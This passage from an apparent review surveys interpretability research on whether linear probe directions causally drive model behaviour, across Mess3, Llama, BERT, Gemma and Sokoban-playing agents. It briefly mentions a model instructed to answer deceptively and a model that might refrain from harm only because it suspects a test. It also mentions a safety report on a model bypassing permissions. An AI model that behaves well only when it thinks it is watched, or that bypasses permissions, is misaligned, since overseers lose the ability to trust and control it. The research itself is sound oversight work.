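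*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports on directions that predict when a language model will abandon its answer. In one small model, the direction passed a properly constructed significance test, but ablating it changed nothing. Ablating a direction with a probe score of 0.710 in another model also had no effect, while ablating one with a score of 0.778 reduced the rate of abandoned answers by 4.8 percentage points. The paper suggests that a direction affects behaviour only when its probe score is well above the level needed for significance, though it does not set a general threshold from three models.

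### Why least squares favours quiet directions

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) explain in *Pretty Linear Liars* how an accurate probe can point in a direction that the network ignores. They describe the activations by their principal directions, which are perpendicular and have coordinates that are uncorrelated across the recordings. They also subtract the averages from the activations and the target, so the constant b drops out.

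Let z be the coordinate along one principal direction. Since the coordinates are uncorrelated, the terms that would link one weight to another cancel, and each weight w minimises its own sum,

Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ, and dividing by n gives

w = cov(z, f) / (var(z) + λ/n).

Without a penalty, the formula divides the covariance by the variance alone. If the activations hardly vary along a direction, even a minute covariance with the target then produces a large weight. Some covariance is unavoidable in a finite sample. For a direction unrelated to the target it is typically about σ_z σ_f / √n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate and the target, so the least-squares weight is about

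σ_f / (σ_z √n),

which grows without limit as the direction gets quieter. Under ridge regression the weight is at most about σ_z σ_f √n / λ, which shrinks to zero instead.

For example, suppose we record a network's activations 10,000 times, along with a target whose variance is 1. The network uses one direction, along which its activations vary a lot, and ignores another, along which their standard deviation is only 0.001. The covariance between the target and the activations along the ignored direction is 0.001 × 1 / 100 = 0.00001, where 100 is the square root of the number of recordings. Chance alone would typically produce a covariance of this size.

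| | Used direction | Ignored direction |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.000001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.00001 |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Weight with λ = 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.00001 |

The least-squares probe gives the ignored direction forty times the weight of the used one. This barely reduces its accuracy, because the ignored coordinate has a standard deviation of only 0.001. Multiplied by the probe's weight of 10, it shifts the prediction by about 0.01, while the used direction shifts it by about 0.5. In ordinary operation, nearly all of the probe's accuracy comes from the direction the network uses.

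The trouble appears when someone intervenes along the probe's weight vector. Suppose that the used coordinate differs by 4 between two runs, and the researcher patches the component along the probe's direction from one run into the other. This changes the activations by

w (w·Δh) / ‖w‖²,

where Δh is the difference between the two runs. With the least-squares weights (0.25, 10), the used coordinate moves by only 0.0025 and almost all of the change goes into the ignored direction. With the ridge weights it moves by practically the full 4.

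Statisticians have long known that least squares is unstable along directions of low variance, but their concern was prediction on new data. Emneby and colleagues point out that predicting well on new data does not show that the network uses the probe's direction. If a low-variance direction reliably covaries with the target, the probe will generalise well but may still point in a direction that the network ignores.

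As λ grows in ridge regression, the variance in the denominator matters less, and the weights become proportional to the covariances with the target. A direction with large variance but no covariance with the target gets no weight, so ridge regression does not simply give the most weight to whatever varies most.

### Comparing probes with a direction chosen by intervention

To judge their probes, Emneby and colleagues needed a direction chosen for its effect on the output. They used Distributed Alignment Search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might implement, then uses gradient descent to search for a rotation of the activations in which patching a coordinate has the effect the algorithm predicts.

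Geiger and colleagues use a network with two hidden units to show why a rotation is needed. The network should output "yes" only if both its inputs are 1. It rotates the pair of inputs by 20° to get the values of the hidden units, then outputs "yes" if they add up to more than 1.8. The units are −0.34 and 0.94 for the inputs (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for (1, 1). If the first unit stood for the first input, copying its value from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run should produce a "yes", but the sum is only 1.54, so the output is still "no". Rotating the units back by 20° recovers the original inputs as coordinates, and copying the first coordinate does produce a "yes".

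The first network that Emneby and colleagues tested is a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models. It predicts the output of Mess3, a random process that moves among three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An ideal observer would track a belief, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which determines the correct probabilities for the next symbol. Earlier researchers had recovered this belief from the network almost perfectly with linear probes, but had not intervened on the activations. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes using every sequence of up to eight symbols, changed the activations to shift the probe's reading to a chosen belief, and compared the network's prediction with the correct one for that belief. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the two predictions.

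For the second test, they used the language model Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", where the next digit gives the decade. They probed for the person's birth year in the activations at the last part of the name. To test a direction, they copied the activations' component along that direction from one person's prompt into another's. If the model uses that direction, its answer should change to the first person's decade.

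| Network | Method | Probe error | Intervention loss | Angle to the optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Least squares | 0.0000946 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge regression | 0.00399 | 0.00195 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | Distributed Alignment Search | 0.00321 | 0.00188 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge regression | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Distributed Alignment Search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

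(In Mess3 the belief has two degrees of freedom, so the comparison is between planes and the table gives the larger of the two angles between them.)

In both networks, the least-squares probe decodes best but is almost at right angles to the direction that changes the output. On Llama, intervening with it gives the same loss as leaving the model alone. On Mess3, ridge regression decodes about 40 times worse than least squares but intervenes about 110 times better. Distributed Alignment Search is trained for the intervention test, so its good performance there is unsurprising. The ridge probes are more informative, because Emneby and colleagues fitted them without any information about interventions and they still come within 30° of the direction it finds.

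The Llama results fit the sampling-noise explanation. Of the 4,096 principal directions, 3,976 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. Directions that had no effect individually might still have influenced the answer in combination, so Emneby and colleagues ran Distributed Alignment Search within the 100 directions that the least-squares probe weighted most heavily. The search found nothing that changed the output, but these directions held only about a third of the probe's squared weight.

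Noise also makes the flaw in Llama's least-squares probe easy to detect. When the researchers held back a fifth of the prompts, the probe's error rose from 0.05 on the prompts it was fitted to, to 0.38 on the others, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. On Mess3 the same test would have misled them, because the least-squares probe still decoded held-out sequences about ten times better than the ridge probe.

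Sampling noise cannot explain the Mess3 result, since the data included every sequence. Emneby and colleagues leave the source of the covariance open. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation is about a billionth, so small that rounding errors in the network's arithmetic may be involved. The result still shows that an excellent probe can be useless for intervention, but the effect could be smaller in networks without a direction of such low variance.

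### How far a penalty helps

The formula shows only that least squares is prone to this failure. It doesn't guarantee that a ridge probe will find a direction the network uses, and the evidence that ridge probes do so comes from two networks, only one of them a language model. In the language model, the ridge probe and Distributed Alignment Search still missed the intended decade by about two and a half decades on average (the square root of the loss).

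Choosing the penalty also requires interventions. As λ increased, the decoding error rose steadily, whereas the intervention loss fell and then rose. A researcher who selected λ for accuracy on the same data would always choose no penalty. Emneby and colleagues instead selected λ by intervention loss, and recommend that others do the same. Ridge regression is therefore a good way to generate candidate directions, but it doesn't replace the causal test.

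Their theory covers numerical targets, but most probes predict classes. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) show in *Navigating Neural Space* that for two classes, the covariance direction that ridge regression approaches under a very large penalty is the difference between the classes' average activations. They inserted artefacts such as timestamps into images and measured how each artefact changed a vision network's activations. The difference between averages matched that change more closely than a classifier's weights did, although the classifier separated the images better.

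In language models, the evidence for this simpler direction is mixed. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) reported that the direction classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression and influenced the model's answers more. *MURANO* (2026) reproduced one of these experiments. Adding the direction to false statements covered 88% of the gap between the model's scores for false and true statements, and subtracting it from true ones covered 98%, close to the original 85% and 97%. But *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several kinds of probe across 48 combinations of model and dataset, and found that the difference of averages had the weakest causal effect.

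Sometimes the penalty makes little difference. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a study of probes for hallucination (invented answers), varied the penalty by a factor of 10,000, and the probes' performance changed by at most 0.8%. Steering along the probe's direction did not correct the answers. The experiment steered at only one layer and one position, so the model may still use the information in some other way.

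### The features behind a truth probe

Tiwari and colleagues found a similar mismatch inside a direction that does affect behaviour. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B factual statements, with an instruction to answer deceptively, and studied a probe that separates true statements from false ones. To see what the probe was reading, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates the activations as a sum of feature directions,

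h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ,

where only a few of the amounts fᵢ are large for any one input. Theirs had 16,384 features.

Tiwari and colleagues ranked these features twice, once by their alignment with the probe, |w·dᵢ|, and once by how much a tiny change in fᵢ would alter the difference between the model's scores for "True" and "False". The top 100 features in the two rankings had 12 in common, where chance would have produced fewer than one, so the rankings are only weakly related.

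They then ablated sets of features and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False".

| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Ranked highly by both probe and output | 13% (16 features) to 27% (54 features) |
| Ranked highly by the probe only | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so general damage does not explain the flips. Removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones, but changed fewer answers. The gap in flipped answers narrowed when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, where removing shared features flipped 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only features flipped 8.5%.

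Removing the shared features did not make the model more honest. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to supply evidence for answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction passed the causal test. The probe's weights alone failed to identify the important features because alignment does not account for how active a feature is, just as the weight of 10 in the worked example does not reflect how little the coordinate varies. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their contribution to the probe's reading, which combines alignment with activity, removing them flipped 17.6% of answers. Sensitivity alone was no better a guide than alignment, as removing the 16 features that ranked highest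 on it flipped only 5.4%. Sensitivity measures the effect of a very small change, and removing a feature can be a large change.

A logistic probe would have given an even less stable list. Tiwari and colleagues fitted one at several penalties, and its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. But of the 30 features weighted most heavily in the unpenalised probe, 23 remained in the top 30 under a weak penalty, 18 under a stronger one and 4 under the strongest.

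## Whether decodability predicts causal use

An accurate probe cannot prove that a network uses a state, but it could still make this more likely. How much more likely depends on how often probes succeed on states that the network uses and how often they succeed on states that it ignores. By Bayes' rule,

odds(used | decodable) = odds(used) × P(decodable | used) / P(decodable | ignored).

If probes succeed on nearly everything, the last ratio is close to 1 and a high score is almost no evidence of causal use. Several studies have measured both decodability and causal effect for the same properties or states, so we can check whether the two are correlated.

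### Removing a property and measuring the loss

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), an early comparison of this kind, tested six grammatical and semantic properties in BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. For each property, Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe on BERT's final activations, then removed the property from those activations and counted how many words BERT still predicted correctly.

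Removing a property takes several rounds. If a probe has the weight vector w, the edit

h′ = h − w (w·h) / ‖w‖²

deletes everything that this probe can read, since w·h′ = 0. A new probe can often recover the property from other directions, so the researchers train one on the edited activations, delete its directions too, and continue until no linear probe beats a constant guess of the commonest label by more than one percentage point. A property with 12 labels uses up to 12 directions in each round, so the total can be large.

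Deleting hundreds of directions would harm a network whatever information they carried, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions as a control. They counted a property as used only if removing it did more damage than removing the random directions. In a second control, they gave the network the true labels and retrained the part after the deletion. Accuracy recovered for every property except dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role, so deleting those had also removed other information.

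| Property | Probe accuracy | Constant guess | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
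| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, an easy task because it could see the word it had to predict. Phrase boundaries were clearly decodable, yet removing them did not lower BERT's accuracy. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found a rank correlation close to zero between probe accuracy and importance (p = 0.871). A rank correlation is 1 if two measures rank things in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

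The result for phrase boundaries is more convincing than the correlation, which is based on six points and depends on how the probes are scored. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but guessing the same label every time already gets 86.1%. If we rank the probes by how far each beats such a guess, their rank correlation with the loss in word prediction rises to 0.77. The losses are also hard to interpret because, without exception, they were larger when more directions were removed.

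Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for the first three properties. With the original method, deleting random directions reduced word prediction accuracy more than deleting the chosen ones for two of the three, which is no evidence of use under the original rule. They then tried two more precise methods. Mean projection deletes one direction per label, the difference between that label's average activation and the average of the rest. LEACE provably removes all linearly readable information about the property. With mean projection, word prediction accuracy fell to 79.5% for dependency labels, 65.4% for the 45 parts of speech and 86.9% for the 12, while random deletions left it at about 94%. LEACE gave smaller losses in the same order. BERT therefore uses these properties,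 though much less than the first experiment suggested, and the property with the highest probe accuracy matters least.

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) compared whole models. It trained syntax probes on 32 language models and tested each model on pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar. Probe accuracy did not clearly predict how well a model did on the pairs. This is weaker evidence about causal use because the study did not change any internal states. Still, if models generally used the syntax that probes can decode, we might expect probe accuracy to predict performance.

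### The wrong place in the network

Elazar and colleagues assumed that if a probe cannot find a piece of information, the network isn't using it, because a network cannot use information it doesn't have. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a case that casts doubt on this assumption. They trained a vision transformer to count from one to ten black squares and rectangles in an image. This type of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a set of activations, called a token, for each patch. It computes its answer from an additional token, called CLS, which gathers information from the patches.

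Suppose one image contains objects A and B, and a second contains only A. The network answers "2" for the first and "1" for the second. In early layers, copying B's token from the first image into the second changed the answer to "2", as expected. In the middle layers, copying A's token also changed the answer from "1" to "2", even though A is in both images, and copying it from the second image into the first changed "2" to "1". A's token must therefore have carried information about the rest of the image.

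Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from single tokens.

| Layers | Count decodable from an object's token | Patching that token changes the answer | Count decodable from CLS | Patching CLS changes the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Hardly | Yes, if it adds or removes an object | Hardly | No |
| Middle | Weakly | Yes | Above 90% | No |
| Final | Above 90% | No | Well | Yes |

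A researcher who relied on the probes would pick the object tokens in the final layers and the CLS token in the middle layers, but patching has no effect in either place.

Huang and Chang suggest that attention, the operation by which tokens exchange information, explains this pattern. In the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to CLS. A change to an object token therefore reaches the answer, while new information from the unpatched objects dilutes a change to CLS. By the final layers, attention has stopped passing the count to CLS, so the object tokens contain the right number but it can no longer affect the answer. Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary, and they did not test it by intervening on attention.

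The weakly decodable tokens may carry only part of the count, which would explain why they still affect the answer. In an image with four objects, where the corrupted version kept only the rectangle, copying in the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2. Adding one square's token raised it to 3 in some layers, but no combination of the rectangle and two squares restored 4. A probe trained to predict the exact total would score poorly on a partial count, though a probe for the right quantity might do well. A low score therefore shows that the network doesn't hold this quantity in this form, not that the state is unused. The findings come from one trained network and 20 pairs of images.

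*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. A probe using all the activations told two tasks apart perfectly in each of the 32 layers, because the tasks use different vocabulary. The causal effect, however, was concentrated around layer 5. A probe limited to the single direction used for the intervention was more informative, but it did well throughout layers 0 to 15 and could not single out layer 5, where it was perfect. The paper calls it a "usable, but not a sufficient, localizer". In a second model, BAGEL, the tasks were decodable only in certain layers, and the single-direction intervention had no effect.

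### Across models and subjects

Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, made one of the larger comparisons. They studied facts such as "Paris is part of France" in four language models and five domains. For each parent concept, such as France, they estimated a direction v in the activations of its members, and then scored the directions in two ways:

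- Accuracy is how often the correct parent has the largest dot product v·h with the activations h of a new member.
- Causality is how often an edit changes the answer as intended. To move Paris to Germany, they add a multiple of v(Germany) − v(France) to the activations for "Paris" in every layer, and count a success if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France.

The tests used branches of the hierarchy held out from estimating the method. Shuffling the parents reduced accuracy from 0.74–0.84 to below 0.02. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits of the same size in random directions succeeded 0.14% of the time.

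| Model | Locations | Research topics | Persons | Organisations | Organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.92 / 0.69 | 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.70 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.12 | 0.88 / 0.64 | 0.96 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.19 | 0.92 / 0.46 | 0.98 / 0.52 | 0.81 / 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.76 / 0.55 | 0.58 / 0.12 | 0.85 / 0.25 | 0.90 / 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.12 |

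(Each cell gives accuracy, then causality.)

Accuracy ranges from about 0.5 to 0.9 or slightly more. Causality is mostly between 0.35 and 0.7, except for research topics, where edits rarely work in any model, and for Qwen3 14B. Averaged over the domains, Qwen3 14B has slightly higher accuracy than Llama 3.1 8B (0.78 against 0.76) but much lower causality (0.30 against 0.49). For organisms, Qwen3 14B has an accuracy of 0.80 and a causality of 0.12, a large gap similar to that of the Sokoban probe mentioned earlier.

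Accuracy and causality correlate at about 0.62 across all 20 cells, but research topics are low on both, and without them the correlation drops to about 0.14. In this study, an unusually low accuracy was a good sign that edits would fail, but differences among the higher accuracies barely predicted how well edits worked.

Accuracy was a better guide to which method to use. On Llama 3.1 8B, averaging the members' activations scored 0.40 for accuracy and 0.16 for causality, a standard linear classifier scored 0.55 and 0.35, and Sakata and colleagues' own method scored 0.75 and 0.56. The methods rank in the same order on both measures, although Sakata and colleagues had tuned theirs for the average of the two. In the comparison of least squares with ridge regression, by contrast, the more accurate probe was worse for intervention.

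The two measures also diverge across domains. When Sakata and colleagues estimated their method in one domain and applied it in another, accuracy often stayed fairly high, but causality dropped sharply, and for some pairs of domains the edits almost never succeeded. They conclude that all domains share some of the cues a probe can read, but that the directions that influence the answer are mostly specific to one domain. Showing that a probe generalises to a new domain therefore doesn't show that edits along its direction will work there.

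### Shared concepts and their effect on the answer

Some correlational measures don't use a probe. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a language model uses the same internal concepts when it reasons in writing as when it answers directly. They had five models answer four sets of questions both ways and used a sparse autoencoder to list the features active at each answer. They then calculated three overlap scores: the cosine similarity between the two lists of feature strengths, the share of all active features that appear in both lists (the Jaccard similarity), and how strongly the features from the direct answer are active after the reasoning.

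For the causal measure, they removed the shared features from the direct run and recorded the fall in the probability of the answer,

Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed).

Removing the shared features together lowered the probability nearly as much as removing the same number of the most active features, while removing random features hardly changed it. But the amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of the effect. Wang and colleagues calculated rank correlations for each layer and found them negligible to weak, with large differences between layers. Some were negative in early layers, and they were higher in late layers except in Llama-3.1-8B. Of the three scores, cosine similarity predicted the effect best and Jaccard similarity worst.

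They also split the questions at the median of each measure. If overlap did not predict causal effect, half of the high-overlap questions would have a high causal effect. The actual share was 54%, 1.08 times as many. In the Bayesian terms above, high overlap multiplies the odds of a large effect by about 1.2, which is very weak evidence. The result concerns how much the shared features matter, not whether they matter at all, so overlap could still be a sensible way to choose what to ablate.

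### Predicting the outcome of an experiment

Researchers often read activations to find out why a model did something. If these readings are good causal evidence, they should help predict what the model would have done under different circumstances. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, tested this on behaviour that models had shown without special training.

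The CHIVE system begins by running a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, with 30 responses to each. An AI investigator picks out surprising behaviour and edits the prompt in 10 to 15 ways to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function with parameters named "max" and "min", and misstated the range of the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30.

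Each experiment yields a claim that a certain edit changes how often the behaviour occurs. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 percentage points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15. A second AI model, the predictor, sees the conversation and the claim and estimates the probability that the claim is true. The question is whether it does better when it can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the first model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools:

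- an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations in ordinary language;
- a natural-language autoencoder, which writes a description of each activation;
- a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature.

None of the tools helped on 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. Each score below is the probability that the predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

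| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

More tool calls, other prompts and a second target model did not change the result. The tools did affect the predictor's individual answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out.

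The tool outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. Karvonen and colleagues searched the natural-language descriptions for explicit statements that the feature caused the behaviour and found them for 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Weaker hints of a causal link appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The predictor could already get most of the information in these hints from the conversation, and adding them improved its score by 0.001.

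One of their failures shows how a plausible reading can mislead. A user asked about the goals that streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The descriptions of its activations were about listing famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had thought of a celebrity. Gemma had actually copied the name from an unrelated tool's default setting, and the behaviour disappeared when the investigator changed that default. In other cases the tools did help, for instance by showing that Gemma was repeating a memorised association that didn't depend on the surrounding code.

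The evaluation was limited by design, because the predictor could not intervene on the activations and all the causes were features of the prompt, which it could read for itself. Allowing interventions would have come close to running the experiment the predictor was supposed to predict. According to a commentary published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, the tools will probably be more useful where editing the prompt is impractical. For example, a model might refrain from harm only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to write a convincing scenario in which it could really hurt someone. The commentary still describes the evaluation as fair and lowers its estimate of the tools' usefulness and reliability.

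This matters for Anthropic's own safety reports, which use such tools. In their blog post on the study, Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report's claim that a model viewed its bypassing of permissions as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed them had it not viewed doing so as legitimate, which is a causal claim. They recommend treating such causal claims as "suggestive evidence" until someone has tested them by intervention.

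### Probes as a first filter

A probe may still help someone who has thousands of candidate states choose which ones to test, even if it isn't right most of the time. In Tiwari and colleagues' truth-probe experiment, for example, the probe's top 100 features included about twenty times as many of the most sensitive features as would be expected by chance, although they missed most of them.

The best evidence for a cheap filter comes from Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*. The method uses no trained probe. It takes the matrix W with which a language model turns its final activations into a score for every word, and applies it to the activations h of an earlier layer:

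predicted word = the one with the largest entry in W · normalise(h).

The filter's score is the fraction of prompts for which this gives the correct word. In 24 matched sets of prompts, each with two possible kinds of answer, Billa compared the filter's highest score in any layer with the largest effect of steering. The two had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. By contrast, a trained probe classified more than 93% of cases correctly in every layer from 0 to 25, including early layers where steering had no effect.

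The matrix helps because it describes how the model turns its activations into word scores. If that process is roughly linear, adding a vector d to h changes the scores by about W·d, apart from the normalisation, so steering works when W·d raises the intended word's score relative to the others. The filter therefore contains some of the causal information that an ordinary probe lacks.

The correlation somewhat overstates how well the score predicts steering, because many of the 24 sets were easy cases that had a score near zero and could not be steered. Among sets scoring above 0.1, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. In an earlier comparison of task families that differed in format and number of answers, it was 0.18 and not statistically significant. The evidence is also limited to tasks with one-word answers.

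A filter of this kind finds states that are about to become the output and will reject states that matter earlier. In Gemma-2-2B, the score was zero in layers 0 to 15 for all five of Billa's main task families. The answers must still depend on those layers, because all the information that later layers get about the prompt passes through them. The middle-layer object tokens in the counting network would probably fail a probe-based filter too, even though they influence the answer.

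The direction with the best probe score is not necessarily the best one to edit. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) looked for directions that determine which of two conflicting instructions a model follows, such as whether to write a bulleted or a numbered list. The direction that best separated the cases steered poorly and made the model refuse or repeat itself. Averaging four separate probes, one for each type of conflict, produced a direction that steered well.

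How much these errors matter depends on whether the rejected candidates are ever tested. If a researcher uses probe scores only to decide what to test first, a misleading score wastes some time. If the researcher never tests the low-scoring states, the errors go unnoticed, so it is worth intervening on a random sample of those states as well. Filtering also saves little compute when there are few candidates. Billa estimates that the filter needs about one-thirtieth of the compute of steering at every layer of a 32-layer model, but steering at every layer takes only 32 runs of the network per prompt.

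## Plans inside agents that play Sokoban

A plan covers many future actions, so an experimenter can edit it and see whether the agent carries out the edited version. Two teams, with one researcher in common, have done this with networks that play Sokoban. They used the same type of network and similar probes, and both found that the planned routes of the boxes steer the agent. But editing the agent's own planned route worked in at least 90% of tests in one study and in about 7% in the other.

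### The puzzle and the network

Hiroyuki Imabayashi invented Sokoban in 1981, according to *Solving Sokoban with forward-backward reinforcement learning* (2021). The player moves in four directions around a walled board and pushes a box one square by walking into it, if the square beyond the box is free. The player cannot pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. The levels in these experiments have an 8-by-8 playing area with four boxes and four targets. The agent receives a reward for each box it puts on a target, a larger reward for finishing the level, and a small penalty for every step.

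Both teams studied a DRC(3,3), a 2019 network design whose initials stand for Deep Repeated ConvLSTM. It has three layers, and each layer's memory is a grid that matches the board. At every step of the game, the network runs through all three layers three times before it chooses a move. The memory carries over between steps. Each layer stores information about a square based mainly on that square and its eight neighbours, together with a rough summary of the whole board, so detailed information spreads about one square at a time.

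Nobody programmed the network to simulate the game or compare possible moves. It learned from rewards alone, so any planning it does came from training. Bush and colleagues trained their network for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels of ordinary difficulty. Taufeeque and colleagues trained theirs for about 2 billion steps, after which it solved 99.3% of ordinary levels and 76.6% of medium ones.

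### Reading the plan from the board

Bush and colleagues trained the square-by-square probes described earlier, which predict the agent's next step onto each square and the next push of a box off it. Each prediction is up, down, left, right or never. The researchers can fill in the correct values only after the agent has finished the level, because those values depend on what the agent goes on to do.

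For most squares the correct value is "never", so a probe could be right most of the time without finding any plan. The team therefore scored its probes by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of the five values with equal weight. The scores below are for the network's final layer.

| Concept | Input to the probe | Probe on the activations | Probe on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's next step onto the square | That square only | 0.85 | 0.23 |
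| | 3 × 3 squares | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Next push of a box off the square | That square only | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| | 3 × 3 squares | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The team also tested whether the network stores its plan as an ordered list of moves. They trained linear probes on the memory of an entire layer to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only a little better than probes trained on the board, although they had 64 times as many weights as the single-square probes. The network apparently organises its plan by location. A list of moves is hard to read from such a plan because routes cross and the arrows do not show which route the agent will follow first.

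The decoded directions form connected arrows from boxes to targets when drawn on the board. The arrows often contain mistakes early in a level, usually in the agent's own route, and most of these mistakes disappear within a few steps.

### Better plans and better play

If the network works out its plan gradually, extra time should improve the plan. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra passes through the network. The plan decoded from each of the three layers became a better predictor of what the agent later did.

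They also built levels that become unsolvable if the agent acts too hastily. One box and its target are at the far end of a corridor. Another target is in the entrance, with a second box beside it. Pushing the nearby box onto the nearby target earns a quick reward but blocks the corridor. When the corridor was two squares long, the agent solved at least half of the levels without extra time, but at fourteen squares it had to wait three steps to do so. In the examples they show, the decoded route grows backwards from the far end of the corridor, and the agent drops the greedy push once the route reaches the entrance.

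The network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained sometimes gains time to plan by walking in a circle without touching a box, mostly at the start of a level, even though each step lowers its reward. The decoded plan for the boxes is worse when a circle begins than at comparable moments in other levels (an F1 of 51% versus 68%), but it then improves faster (0.96 percentage points per step versus 0.60). When the researchers made the network wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

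Making the agent wait is an intervention, but it acts on the entire network. Extra time could improve the decoded plan and the agent's play separately:

decoded plan ← time to think → better play.

The same caution applies to a result from training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network after every million steps for the first 50 million. They trained new probes to decode each copy's plans, and counted how many more of 1,000 medium levels the copy could solve when it had to wait for five steps. The quality of the decoded plans and the gain from waiting rose together, and copies with poorly formed plans gained little. Copies whose decoded plans improved more during the wait also gained more from it.

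This parallel is what we would expect if the network uses the plan. But much changes in the first fifth of an agent's training, and any two abilities that develop in that period will be correlated across the saved copies. The probe's score could also rise partly because the agent's behaviour becomes more consistent and so easier to predict. The parallel is most useful as a test that this explanation could have failed. If the plan had formed long after the agent began to benefit from waiting, it could not have explained the benefit.

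### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test for causation, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. In one set, the agent has to walk to the part of the board that contains all the boxes and targets. In the other, it has to push a box to a target. There were 25 designs of each type, and rotating and reflecting them gave 200 levels. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

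To steer the agent, the researchers added the probe's weight vector for a chosen value to the numbers that a layer stores for a square. At each step of the game, they added the vector for "never" at every square of the short route. At the first square of the long route, they added the vector for the direction that leads along that route, until the agent had stepped onto that square. For boxes, they did this at the box's starting square until the agent had pushed the box off it. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used random vectors of similar length.

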